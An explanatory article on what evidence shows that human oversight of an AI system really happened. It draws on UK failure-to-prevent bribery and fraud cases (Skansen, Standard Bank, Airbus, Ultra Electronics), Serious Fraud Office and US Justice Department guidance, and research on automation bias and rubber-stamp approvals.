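# What evidence should show that human oversight of an AI system really happened

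## What are human oversight and a failure-to-prevent offence?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system, or reviews what it produces, and has the power to change or stop what it does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and UK data protection law counts a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". Many companies also promise human oversight in their own policies. Writing such a policy and collecting signatures under it is much easier than showing afterwards that anyone checked the system or its output.

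Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to screen job applications. The tool recommends which applicants to refuse, and a hiring manager has to click "approve" before each rejection goes out. Over a year she approves several thousand. Then a rejected applicant complains, and the firm has to prove that the manager reviewed the refusals. It can produce a policy promising human review, her training certificate, and a log with her name and a time beside every approval. Each log entry is a sign-off, a recorded approval with no account of what the approver checked. The firm would have the same records whether she read every application with care or approved them all without opening any. In the second case, the firm has only paper compliance, meaning policies, certificates and signatures that don't affect what people do.

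Criminal law has dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. In the UK, a company whose employee pays a bribe to win it business commits a separate offence, known as a failure-to-prevent offence, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Such offences are not specific to AI, and the firm above would not commit one merely because its manager was careless. They are useful here because they require an organisation to prove that its internal controls were good enough even though somebody got past them.

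### Three forms of oversight

The hiring manager approves each output before it takes effect. A person can also watch a system while it runs and step in when something looks wrong, or check a sample of its outputs afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these arrangements by what the person causes. Approval is a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. Live monitoring is a "switch", because the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. An older scale of automation levels puts the two next to each other. At the lower level the computer acts if a human approves, and at the higher level it acts unless a human vetoes within a set time. If the human falls asleep, the computer therefore acts only at the higher level.

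A reviewer who checks a sample afterwards can no longer change the decisions in it. What she can do is change later ones, by having someone adjust the system's settings or retrain it. The dividing line is whether the output has taken effect, however much time has passed. If the firm held back a week's rejections until someone had gone through the batch, that reviewer could still stop them, and Baum and Laux would group her with the live monitors. (They also describe a form in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them in the light of how it behaves. They expect this to matter more for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.)

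These arrangements leave different evidence of oversight. Approval creates a record for every case, because the process stops without one, but the record is the same whether or not anyone looked at the case. When an attentive live monitor finds no reason to intervene, the system's outputs are the same as if nobody had been watching. A sample check can leave a good record of the work done, but only for the cases in the sample, and it comes too late for applicants who have already been rejected.

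*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates human approval of every output as the strongest form of control. It is also the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is not an overseer, because an overseer needs the preparation and the capacity to correct the process from outside it. Their definition is narrower than official usage. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) as people supervising the system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. The hiring manager could count as an overseer under that definition, but only if she assessed the system's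 outputs.

### What makes oversight effective

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework paper posted in May 2026, set out what an overseer needs. The twenty authors come from fields including psychology, law and computer science, and they judge oversight by its results: it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide the work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, overseers need three things:

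- the right information, available in time;
- the ability to notice the signs of trouble in it;
- the ability to interpret those signs correctly.

A person overseeing an AI system can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if some action is workable in the circumstances.

One of the paper's worked examples, similar to the case above, is an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, and they are worse still if the applicant's first language is not English, so a score can fall for reasons unrelated to the job. A manager who sees only the score cannot know this, so in the example she has a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio. She still has to notice the warning while handling many applicants in limited time, and understand that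 transcription errors may have lowered the score. Then she needs the freedom to ignore the score and enough time to assess the applicant herself.

Even then, she would miss some faults. If the system marks down one group of applicants, the pattern shows only across many cases. So Gaube and colleagues add a technician who watches the aggregate figures, and compliance officers who judge whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. Baum and Laux favour such layers because a person who has to click for the process to move is part of that process, and someone outside it can judge it with more distance. But when Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in the hiring example, they found that layers could leave neither of two designated overseers responsible.

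*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Much of this overlaps with the 2026 framework, but it puts more weight on the person. Someone lacks self-control in this sense if their monitoring job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A reviewer who knows what is wrong and could fix it, but mainly wants to clear the queue, lacks fitting intentions. The paper also warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that by default ignores what the reviewer does.

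Neither list includes thresholds. Gaube and colleagues tried theirs on four worked examples (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis), which tested whether people could use the framework to describe oversight, but not whether oversight that meets the conditions prevents more harm. A firm that has to prove its case could document most of the conditions, such as what the manager's screen displayed and whether she had authority to reject a recommendation. But those documents would show only that she was able to review the refusals, not that she actually reviewed them.

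She might also have looked without really checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues, quoting earlier research, describe people who use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People also make the opposite mistake of overriding sound outputs. Gaube and colleagues note that employers can make automation bias worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Automation bias complicates the evidence because people can show it while acting in good faith. The hiring manager may honestly testify that she considered every refusal, when in most cases she read the recommendation first and found no reason in the application to reject it.

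### How a failure-to-prevent offence works

Criminal law long had trouble holding companies responsible for crimes committed by the people who worked for them. *The Compliance Conundrum*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that before the bribery offence, a prosecutor could convict an organisation of corruption only by showing that the guilty individual represented its "directing mind and will". In a large company, the person who pays the bribe may be many levels below anyone who fits that description.

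Parliament responded by making failure to prevent the crime an offence in itself, and has done so for three kinds of crime. Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* covers bribery. The whole Act came into force on 1 July 2011, according to *The Bribery Act 2010* by the accountancy body ICAEW. The *Criminal Finances Act 2017* covers the facilitation of tax evasion. Section 45 applies to UK taxes and has been fully in force since 30 September 2017, and section 46 applies to foreign taxes. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* covers fraud and took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, which are those that meet at least two of three criteria: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million.

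The Home Office's official guidance on the fraud offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), gives the example of a company with a permit to discharge limited amounts of waste into a river. The company must report its discharges to the Environment Agency. The head of its technical department rigs the monitoring system. The company releases more pollution than the permit allows and reports false figures, which spares it a penalty.

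The offence requires a crime by an associated person, meaning someone who acts for the organisation. The head of department qualifies because he is an employee. Under the fraud offence, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services on the organisation's behalf also qualify, with or without a contract. An outside accountant who provides services *to* the company does not qualify. The individual need not have been convicted, but if nobody has prosecuted him, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that he committed the fraud.

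For fraud, the prosecution must also show that the person who committed it intended to benefit the organisation or its clients. No benefit has to result, and it need not be the person's main motive. The Home Office gives the example of a salesperson who mis-sells to raise her own commission, which also raises the company's sales. The bribery offence similarly requires an intention to win or keep business or a business advantage, but section 45 on tax evasion has no such requirement.

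At that point the organisation is liable. The prosecution does not have to show that any director ordered the fraud or knew of it, so the river company can be liable even if its board believed every figure it saw.

For the defence, the burden of proof moves to the organisation. It must prove on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not) that it had the required procedures. This standard is lower than the one the prosecution has to meet, but the organisation loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or there is hardly any.

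The court judges a company's procedures as they stood when the crime took place. The 2017 and 2023 Acts state this expressly, and the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, interprets the bribery offence the same way in its *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme*. Controls introduced after the crime therefore cannot supply the defence. They can still influence whether the SFO prosecutes or offers a deferred prosecution agreement, a court-approved deal that suspends the prosecution while the company meets conditions. The Home Office also warns that a court may find a risk assessment unfit for purpose if nobody had reviewed it recently enough.

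The three offences differ in what the organisation must prove. For bribery, it must prove that it had "adequate procedures". For tax evasion and fraud, it must prove either that it had such procedures as it was "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect, or that it was not reasonable to expect any, a defence the Bribery Act lacks. Read literally, "adequate" sounds like the harder test, because procedures that have just failed to stop a bribe hardly seem adequate. It is less clear how much difference the wording makes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Review of the UK Bribery Act 2010* (2019) summarises a House of Lords committee report that covered the debate. The government then rejected the Lords' call to clarify the defence, according to the law firm Ashfords' *Anti-bribery Procedures* (2019). Courts have had few occasions to settle the question, and the best known is the 2018 trial of a small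 refurbishment company, Skansen Interiors. The official guidance on bribery and on fraud rests on very similar sets of six principles, so the gap may be narrow in practice.

Under either word, the fact that a crime occurred does not settle whether the procedures were good enough. The Serious Fraud Office accepts that an isolated failure need not mean that the procedures were inadequate. It also does not accept a policy as proof that they worked, and says that a compliance programme must be more than a "paper exercise". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) takes a similar view of recorded human review in AI. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which human control weakens but still appears to be in place, and warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harm. A firm with a log of approvals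 and a company with an anti-fraud policy therefore face the same problem of proving that a control operated, and not only that it existed.

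## What have courts made of "adequate procedures" defences?

Courts have had little chance to rule on the defence because companies charged with failing to prevent bribery rarely fight the charge. Writing in the New Law Journal in July 2021, ten years after the Bribery Act came into force, the barrister Allison Clare knew of only one contested case in which a company had relied on its procedures. A jury convicted that company, Skansen Interiors, in 2018. Judges have written more about failed controls when approving deferred prosecution agreements, but by then the company has already accepted that its procedures were inadequate.

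### The Skansen trial

Skansen refurbished offices, mostly in London, and its staff of about 30 worked in one open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts together worth £6 million. The fullest account of what followed is *The jury is out on compliance* by CMS, the law firm that defended Skansen and lost. The prosecution alleged that a project manager at DTZ, the company that had invited the bids, had taken bribes to pass Skansen inside information or recommend it to his colleagues.

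Skansen paid £10,000 in two instalments and offered a further £29,000. The money went to a separate company connected to the project manager, which sent invoices for surveys, drawings and consultancy that it never provided. Senior managers who were part of the scheme approved the invoices. When someone questioned why the invoices had been charged to these projects, the managers told the accounts team to move them to an unrelated cost code for overseas subsistence.

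A new chief executive arrived in January 2014. The managing director told him about the arrangement, passed it off as genuine, and said that £29,000 was still due. The explanation worried the chief executive, and he began an internal investigation. He also found that the company had no anti-bribery policy and introduced one. The managing director agreed to follow it, but a few days later he tried to make the third payment. The company stopped the payment, dismissed him and the commercial director, and reported the matter to the National Crime Agency and the City of London Police. It then gave the police extensive help, which included disclosing confidential legal advice.

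The Crown Prosecution Service prosecuted the company anyway. By then Skansen was dormant and had no assets, but the prosecution said a conviction would "send a message" to the industry about having adequate procedures. It had ruled out a deferred prosecution agreement because a dormant company had nothing to gain from one. The managing director and the project manager had both pleaded guilty to bribery offences, so the main issue at trial was whether Skansen's procedures were adequate. The trial lasted two days, according to Mondaq, and ended in a guilty verdict. The only sentence available was an absolute discharge, which imposes no punishment.

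Skansen argued that a small, local firm did not need elaborate controls. Its long-standing policies told staff to deal honestly and openly with third parties, and a laminated copy of one hung on the office wall. Invoices needed several levels of approval before payment. The two contracts contained standard clauses against bribery, and emails showed that the managing director knew he had to avoid it. A junior finance clerk gave evidence about the company's honest ethos, and the defence argued that she could reasonably assume her senior managers shared it. Skansen also cited the £29,000 payment it had stopped as evidence that its procedures worked.

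The prosecution answered that none of the policies was specific to bribery, and that Skansen had not responded to the 2010 Act with a new policy or even a reminder to staff. Nobody had explicit responsibility for anti-bribery compliance. Few records from the time showed any effort to build a culture of compliance. Any employee could open the general policies on the company's servers, but Skansen had never checked that staff had read them, and there was no evidence of training. The prosecution contrasted this with the approach of the new chief executive, who had emailed his policy to everyone, required staff to click a voting button to confirm that they would comply, and kept the responses in their personnel records.

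According to Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018), the prosecution also treated the introduction of that policy as acceptance that the earlier arrangements were deficient. This argument is hard for a company to answer, because each improvement it makes to its controls after a crime makes the old ones look weaker.

These criticisms are the prosecution's arguments, not findings. A jury gives no reasons, and *The Jury is Out on Compliance*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, points out that the judge did not give her own view of where Skansen had fallen short. The jurors may have agreed with every criticism or with only one, or they may have thought that procedures which let the managing director pay bribes could not be adequate. CMS and other firms sensibly advise clients to write a specific policy, make someone responsible for it and keep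 training records, but the verdict does not show that a company which had done all of this would have been acquitted. CMS also mentions that Skansen had no documented way for staff to report a concern about senior managers without going through them. The prosecution did not press this weakness, but it looks at least as important on these facts as those it did.

### What "adequate" means

The judge left it almost entirely to the jurors to decide whether Skansen had proved its defence, and directed them that the words "adequate" and "procedures" had their "everyday meaning".

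Clare thinks this is unsatisfactory. Jurors know what each word means, but that doesn't help them much in judging a large company's anti-bribery system, particularly if an employee has deliberately evaded it. She expects the approach to add to the worry that juries will treat the bribe itself as proof that the procedures were inadequate. Since the company bears the burden of proof, it also has to play "an expensive guessing game" about what will satisfy a jury. Clare was one of the Serious Fraud Office's barristers in two of the three cases discussed below, so this criticism does not come only from defence lawyers.

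A House of Lords committee considered the wording in its 2019 review of the Act. Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who had approved the first deferred prosecution agreement, told the committee he would be "very happy to accept" that a judge would construe "adequate" to mean, in effect, "reasonable in all the circumstances", the phrase Parliament has since used for tax evasion and fraud. The committee read the word the same way. It asked for clearer guidance rather than an amendment to the Act, but the government refused to provide it.

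That reading does not bind any court, because the judge gave it to a committee and not in a ruling. It is still the best indication of how a court would interpret "adequate" if a company pressed the point. On this reading, the jury should ask what anyone could reasonably have expected of the company when the bribe took place, given its size and risks. Skansen's argument about its 30 staff and single room was therefore a proper one, even though it lost.

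According to Clare, the Law Commission, which proposed the offence, did not want it to catch "ethically well-run companies which have made an error" in a particular case. The Commission distinguished carelessness that even a good system cannot eliminate from carelessness that shows the system is missing or inadequate. Its examples of carelessness that should be excused under the defence included an employee who did the anti-bribery part of his job badly because he was distracted by a job search, and an employee of a newly acquired company who had not yet understood how the new owner's policies worked.

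The Commission wanted an offence of *negligently* failing to prevent bribery, but the Act that Parliament passed does not mention negligence, so these examples are background and not law. They do suggest that a company whose reviewer missed something could admit the lapse, but would need evidence that the system around that reviewer normally worked.

### Three companies that conceded the point

To get a deferred prosecution agreement, a company agrees on a statement of facts with the prosecutor. A judge then decides whether the agreement is in the interests of justice and whether its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Three of these cases describe in some detail how written controls failed to prevent bribery.

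Standard Bank's deferred prosecution agreement in 2015 was the first in the UK. In 2012 the bank and a Tanzanian sister company, Stanbic, were competing to raise money for the government of Tanzania. The deal stalled until Stanbic raised the proposed fee from 1.4% to 2.4% of the proceeds, with the extra 1% going to a "local partner" whose chairman was the head of Tanzania's revenue authority. The banks raised $600 million, so the partner received $6 million, and there is no evidence that it did any work for the money. Most of it left the partner's account in cash within ten days. Leveson (2015) recorded in *SFO v Standard Bank plc* that the prosecution did not allege that anyone at Standard Bank knew of a bribe. Its case was that the bank had inadequate procedures and had failed to recognise the risk. When he gave final approval, Leveson repeated his view that the arrangement had many hallmarks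 of bribery and "could and should have been prevented".

Airbus paid a much larger settlement in January 2020, about €991 million in the UK alone. The charges covered Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ghana, and much of the conduct involved "business partners", outside agents whom Airbus paid to help it win sales. Airbus had written policies on choosing and paying these agents, but Sharp (2020), in *Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Airbus SE*, found that until September 2014 they were "easily bypassed or breached", and that the corporate culture permitted bribery.

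The most recent of the three agreements, dated 1 May 2026, is with Ultra Electronics, a British defence manufacturer. It covers an airport technology contract Ultra won in Oman and two bids it lost in Algeria. In Oman, a joint venture controlled by Ultra paid a consultant about £1.3 million. The parties agree that one can infer that some or all of this money was for an official who had helped with the bid. Ultra accepted that its procedures were inadequate and agreed to pay a penalty of about £10.1 million, plus £4.8 million in costs.

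In *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd* (Hilliard, 2026), an ineffective compliance programme earned the company little credit. The prosecution listed the programme's failure among the reasons to prosecute, and its existence, with the improvements Ultra had made since, among the reasons for an agreement. When the penalty was set, Ultra's "some effort" to prevent bribery counted as a sign of lesser culpability, but it was not enough to move the company out of the highest category.

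These judgments are weak precedent on what counts as adequate. In each case the company had given up the defence before the hearing, so nobody argued that its procedures were good enough and the judge did not have to decide. In Standard Bank's case, the Director of the Serious Fraud Office had concluded that the bank had no realistic prospect of raising the defence, and Leveson reported that conclusion. Reed Smith (2015), a law firm, advised treating the judgment's comments on the defence with caution for this reason, and thought that some of its analysis would have benefited from contested argument. In the Ultra case, the court made no findings of fact and worked from a statement that the company accepted as true to the best of its knowledge.

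A company in this position has good reasons not to argue, and might prefer to concede even a respectable defence. Ultra received a 45% discount for its admissions and co-operation. Airbus estimated that a conviction could put more than €200 billion of future revenue at risk, because governments might bar it from public contracts. A guilty plea produces no ruling on the defence either. Clifford Chance reports that the construction consultancy Sweett Group pleaded guilty to failing to prevent bribery and received a £1.4 million fine and a confiscation order of more than £850,000.

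The agreements are better evidence of how controls fail than of what the law requires. The Serious Fraud Office checks what companies tell it. In the Airbus case, it searched documents itself, attended interviews and obtained records from third parties. But the controls had failed in Skansen and in the cases behind all three agreements, and there is no acquittal to compare them with that would show what sufficient procedures look like.

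The defence may next be tested in the prosecution of United Insurance Brokers, a UK insurance company accused of failing to stop people acting for it from bribing Ecuadorian officials. The Serious Fraud Office's *United Insurance Brokers Limited* (2025) dates the alleged conduct from October 2013 to March 2016. The office charged the company in April 2025, and the case moved to Southwark Crown Court that June. The trial is listed for June 2027. If the company relies on its procedures, a jury will again decide without giving reasons, so any new law is likely to come from the judge's directions or an appeal.

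### The kinds of proof that failed

The prosecution argued that Skansen's written policies were too general. Standard Bank's policy was unclear about who had to check an outside partner when two companies from the same group worked together, which mattered a great deal in the Tanzanian deal. The head of the bank's deal team took the policy to mean that Standard Bank did not have to make any enquiries.

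Ultra's policy was quite precise, but it led the company to misjudge which agents needed extensive checks. It set the level of checks by the score of the agent's country on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. A score of 4 or less out of 10 meant high risk. Algeria scored 2.9 in 2011, so agents there needed extensive checks. In 2012 the index moved to a scale of 100 and Algeria scored 34, but Ultra did not change its threshold. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *Statement of Facts*, which Ultra agreed to, the company therefore classed Algeria and several other high-risk countries as low risk. Employees could follow the policy exactly and still skip the checks it was meant to require.

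Skansen had no evidence of training on its policies, and Ultra had only limited and incomplete attendance records. Better records would have filled those gaps, but they would not have helped Standard Bank much. The bank trained its staff, but the training gave too little guidance on deals in which a sister company brought in a consultant, which was the situation the deal team faced. A promise to comply did not stop Skansen's managing director, who agreed to the new anti-bribery policy days before he tried to break it. The prosecution held up the chief executive's voting buttons as the better practice. They were better evidence that staff had received the policy, but they did not show that anyone would act on it.

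In 2012 Airbus had a private company review its compliance programme and received an anti-corruption certificate for the programme's *design*. The UK charges cover bribery from July 2011 to June 2015, so Airbus held the certificate for much of that period. Sharp noted the certificate and the written policies, but described "serious weaknesses" in how the company's compliance and oversight worked. A certificate of this kind can be accurate about the documents the reviewer saw, but it does not cover what employees do with them.

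Each company could point to some form of approval, but the approvals failed for different reasons. At Skansen, some of the managers approving the invoices were part of the scheme, so extra levels of approval offered little protection. The accounts team recoded the invoices, but on the instructions of the same managers.

Airbus had a committee to approve its business partners, whose members at various times included the chief financial officer and the chief compliance officer. It had trouble meeting monthly, as it was supposed to. To speed things up, it set up two subcommittees, in which the head of operations at the unit that arranged the deals with business partners played a leading part. Some committee members knew of the wrongdoing or took part in it. The others received incomplete or false information about how Airbus had found a partner, how much it had promised to pay and who would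 ultimately get the money. Sharp concluded that the committees could not provide "effective or properly informed oversight". Genuine minutes would have shown that senior people had met and approved a partner, but very little about whether they had assessed it.

Standard Bank relied on Stanbic's approval of the local partner. Stanbic had checked the partner only as a bank checks a new customer opening an account. It filled in a checklist, searched the company register and collected identity documents and a reference. The checklist marked the account "high risk" without making the reason clear. Stanbic produced no document discussing the chairman's government post. Standard Bank had no control over this work and asked no questions about it, so neither bank examined whether the partner was a channel for a bribe.

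At Ultra, bid approvals were often missing. Its policy called them "a key part of the Group's internal control system" and required an authorised form for every bid. Nobody has found a final form for the Oman project, which was then the group's largest by value. For one of the Algerian bids, there was only an incomplete draft. For the other, staff completed a form several months after the bid was submitted. It stated that Ultra would not appoint an agent for the bid, although Ultra had already carried out limited checks on the role of an agent. This last form shows that the existence of a record doesn't prove compliance, since a reviewer who checked only that a form was on file would have missed the problems with its date and contents.

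**Warnings that changed nothing.** People inside these companies did notice problems. When an Ultra manager described the political connections of the group's Omani partner as an acceptable risk, the company secretary told him that he was missing the point. The secretary asked how he knew that the partner had dealt ethically with the government, and the manager replied, "I don't!" This exchange took place in October 2011, nearly two months after the joint venture with that partner had been registered. The following April, a project director learned that an invoice was on its way from a consultant with useful government contacts. He wrote that it did "not sit comfortably" with him, and suggested talking about it in person instead of by email. In May a colleague approved the first invoice, for payment into an individual's personal bank account. (Hilliard made no findings against any individual,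 and some of those involved deny wrongdoing.)

Airbus employees went further in Ghana. In September 2011 an outside report on a proposed partner warned that one of its shareholders might be a close relative of a senior Ghanaian official. Several employees, including one with compliance duties, responded by replacing the partner on paper with a company that had already passed Airbus's checks and could hand the money on. The report had identified the problem, and the employees used it to work out what to hide.

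So a record that somebody raised a concern can hurt a company as easily as help it, because it shows that the risk was visible. Whether it also shows that a control worked depends on what happened next, and in these examples the payments or the relationship went ahead.

**Payments that the company stopped** are the strongest kind of proof in the four cases, because somebody's check changed the outcome, but they still did not supply the defence. This may be because, as Clare explains, a person commits bribery by *offering* an improper advantage, whether or not the money arrives. Skansen had already won the contracts and paid £10,000 by the time it blocked the £29,000. Stopping a payment may therefore only reduce the punishment.

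Airbus stopped larger sums after an internal audit found significant breaches of its compliance policies. In October 2014, it froze payments to business partners in its commercial aircraft division, which blocked a further $55 million that employees had offered in connection with sales to AirAsia. A new committee then reviewed the outstanding commitments. Some of its members had known of the earlier wrongdoing or taken part in it, but the committee refused to release money for the second Ghana sale without further checks. The company standing in for the original partner declined to be interviewed, failed the checks, and received no further commission. Sharp gave Airbus credit for preventing these payments when she considered whether to approve the agreement. The employees had made their corrupt offers before the controls took effect, and Airbus still had to accept that it had failed to prevent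 bribery.

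## What evidence do prosecutors ask for when a company says its controls worked?

Prosecutors examine a company's controls when deciding whether to charge it, and they publish the questions they ask. The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) issued its current guidance on 26 November 2025. According to Global Compliance News (2025), this guidance replaced a text from January 2020 and now covers the defence to failure to prevent fraud. The US Department of Justice also publishes its questions, and since September 2024 some of them have been about how companies use AI.

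### How the SFO examines a compliance programme

The Serious Fraud Office may evaluate a programme when it decides whether to prosecute, whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement, and what compliance terms to put in one. It may also have to judge whether a company could prove its defence to the bribery offence or the fraud offence. After a conviction, the programme can affect the sentence. (One way to measure the harm in a bribery case is the cost the company avoided by not having proper controls.)

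The two defences depend on the company's procedures at the time of the crime, but when deciding whether to prosecute, the SFO also considers the programme at the time of charge. For a deferred prosecution agreement, it considers the programme when the offence took place, when the company reported it and when the two sides make the agreement. A company therefore needs dated records, because it can't use only the current version of its review procedure to show what its reviewers were supposed to do two years earlier.

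The SFO can accept voluntary disclosures and interviews, but it can also compel people to produce documents and answer questions, interview suspects, and put questions directly to the company. It considers compliance early in an investigation, because evidence of how a programme failed may also be evidence of the crime. The SFO treats compliance material as relevant to its investigations, so anyone who destroys or falsifies it when they know or suspect that the SFO is investigating risks committing an offence.

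Interviews let investigators compare the written procedure with what staff remember doing. The hiring manager's sign-offs would look much weaker as evidence of oversight if she said that she usually approved the day's refusals all at once.

The SFO gives little weight to the existence of policies, since many organisations have some. It tries to "get behind the pronouncements" and find out how policies affect conduct. A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* reports that in every failure-to-prevent bribery case the SFO had brought by late 2025, the organisation had some procedures, but people sidestepped them or nobody enforced them. The SFO accepts the activities and outcomes that result from a policy as evidence of whether it works. For a policy of reviewing every rejection, these might include rejections the manager reversed or cases she sent back with a question.

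The SFO accepts that an isolated failure does not make procedures inadequate, but this helps a company only if it can show that the failure was isolated. To do that, it needs evidence of the occasions when the control worked, which is harder to collect than evidence of the failure. Dechert's *SFO Revamps Its Corporate Compliance Guidance* (2025) therefore advises companies to keep records of the programme in practice and of how they have reviewed and adjusted it. No company can be sure that such records will be enough, because the SFO says there are no preordained answers and Regulation Tomorrow describes the guidance as still "relatively high level".

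### A separate check on approvals

The SFO gives one concrete example of a sound control. It is an approval process combined with a system for checking, for instance through periodic audits, that the necessary approvals are in place and that people adhere to them. The purpose is to guard against people getting around the control.

An auditor doing this must check whether every transaction that needed approval received it, and whether each one then went ahead as approved. Ultra's missing bid forms would have failed the first check. The form stating that Ultra would not appoint an agent should have failed the second, if the auditor had compared it with the company's other records.

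The audit produces a record by someone who did not give the approvals and has less reason to defend them. An audit report that lists four missing approvals and what managers did about each is better evidence of a working control than a file in which every form is complete, because someone must have looked to find the gaps.

For AI review, though, an audit like this can miss the main problem, which is that a reviewer can give the required approval without doing the work. At the hiring firm, an auditor who checked only for approvals would find one behind every rejection, even if the manager had never opened an application. To discover that, the auditor would have to examine the reviews themselves, perhaps by redoing some of them. The SFO's example also offers limited protection when the approver has false information, as some members of Airbus's committee did.

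### The six principles

For more detail, the SFO refers to the Ministry of Justice's guidance on the bribery offence and the Home Office's guidance on the fraud offence. Both have six principles, in a slightly different order. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of evidence that would fit each principle, but none of these examples is a legal requirement.

| Principle | What the organisation should do | Evidence that would support it |
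|---|---|---|
| Top-level commitment | Senior managers commit to prevention and foster a culture that never accepts bribery or fraud | Board minutes with questions about control failures; a profitable deal that managers turned down |
| Risk assessment | Assess its exposure, document the assessment and keep it up to date | Dated versions that show what changed and why |
| Proportionate procedures | Have clear, practical procedures that suit its risks and size, and enforce them | The written procedure, with records of staff using it and managers acting on breaches |
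| Due diligence | Check those who act on its behalf, in proportion to the risk | Files showing which sources staff consulted and how they resolved doubts; agents the company refused |
| Communication and training | Make sure that staff understand the policies | Training content that matches the risks; test results; questions that staff later asked the compliance team |
| Monitoring and review | Check the procedures and improve them where necessary | Audit findings and the changes that followed |

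The fraud principles are slightly stricter than the bribery ones. Under them, senior managers should reject profit that depends on fraud, and the risk assessment should be "dynamic" rather than "periodic". Reviews should also draw on investigations, whistleblowing and information from the organisation's own sector. Ultra's country threshold, which stayed the same when the index behind it changed scale, would be hard to defend under either set of principles.

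Some of this evidence is much easier to produce than the rest. A company can collect training records without changing anything else it does, but it can show that it refused an agent only if it did so.

### The US Justice Department's questions

US bribery law has no equivalent of the adequate procedures defence. A company can be liable for a crime that an employee commits in the course of his work, even if its controls were good. The controls matter because prosecutors consider them when they investigate a company, decide whether to charge it and negotiate a plea or other agreement. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out three "fundamental questions" for them to ask:

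1. Is the compliance programme well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to work?
3. Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors may ask about a company's controls both at the time of the offence and at the time they decide on charges. A company might have a good answer for one but not the other. Airbus's anti-corruption certificate, for instance, was relevant only to the time of the offence.

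The Criminal Division added its questions on AI in September 2024. The Deputy Attorney General had asked for them that March, according to a speech by the head of the division, printed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. The definition of AI includes any system "designed to approximate a cognitive task", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so it would cover the hiring tool.

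Several of the questions prosecutors ask are about risk. According to the National Law Review's summary, they ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, how it limits unintended consequences, and how it guards against misuse by insiders. JD Supra's *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance* quotes in full other questions that are closer to human oversight. Prosecutors ask whether the company has controls to monitor whether its AI is reliable and lawful, and to keep it to its intended purposes. They also ask how the company monitors and enforces accountability for AI, how it trains employees, and "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?"

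The question about a baseline probably means that a company should know how well people make the same decisions, so that it can compare the AI with them. The hiring firm, for example, would need to know how often its managers turned down suitable applicants before it bought the tool. Its log of approvals can't supply this, because the manager saw each recommendation before she decided, which makes her agreement with the tool a poor measure of her accuracy or the tool's. A baseline could also help the firm if it showed that the tool made fewer mistakes than managers had made without it.

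The same speaker, Nicole Argentieri, gave "false approvals and documentation generated by AI" as an example of the schemes that controls should catch. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to doubt even a detailed approval record unless other evidence supports it. They may also compare budgets. Corporate Compliance Insights quotes Daniel Kahn, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, as saying that the department wants to understand any disparity between the resources a company gives its business and those it gives compliance. A firm might struggle to explain that disparity if it paid for a tool to process thousands of applications but left one manager to review them between other duties.

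### What changed in December 2026

The September 2024 questions still stand, but the department has now added to them. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memo on companies that develop or use AI. As Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains, prosecutors should find out whether the company kept records that "permit a reliable account" of what the AI did and of what people did in using it, including their instructions, decisions and warnings. (The memo uses the term "Super Intelligence", as a September executive order requires, but this covers many ordinary business tools as well.)

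This is closer to the problem of proving human oversight than any of the 2024 questions. The hiring firm's log records only one human action, the click, and would leave out any warning anyone had given the manager about the tool.

Blanche's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also ask about zero data retention, where the AI model's provider does not store prompts and outputs. They will consider whether this choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A firm might choose zero data retention to protect applicants' privacy, but unless it kept its own copy of the outputs, it could not show what output the manager had received from the tool.

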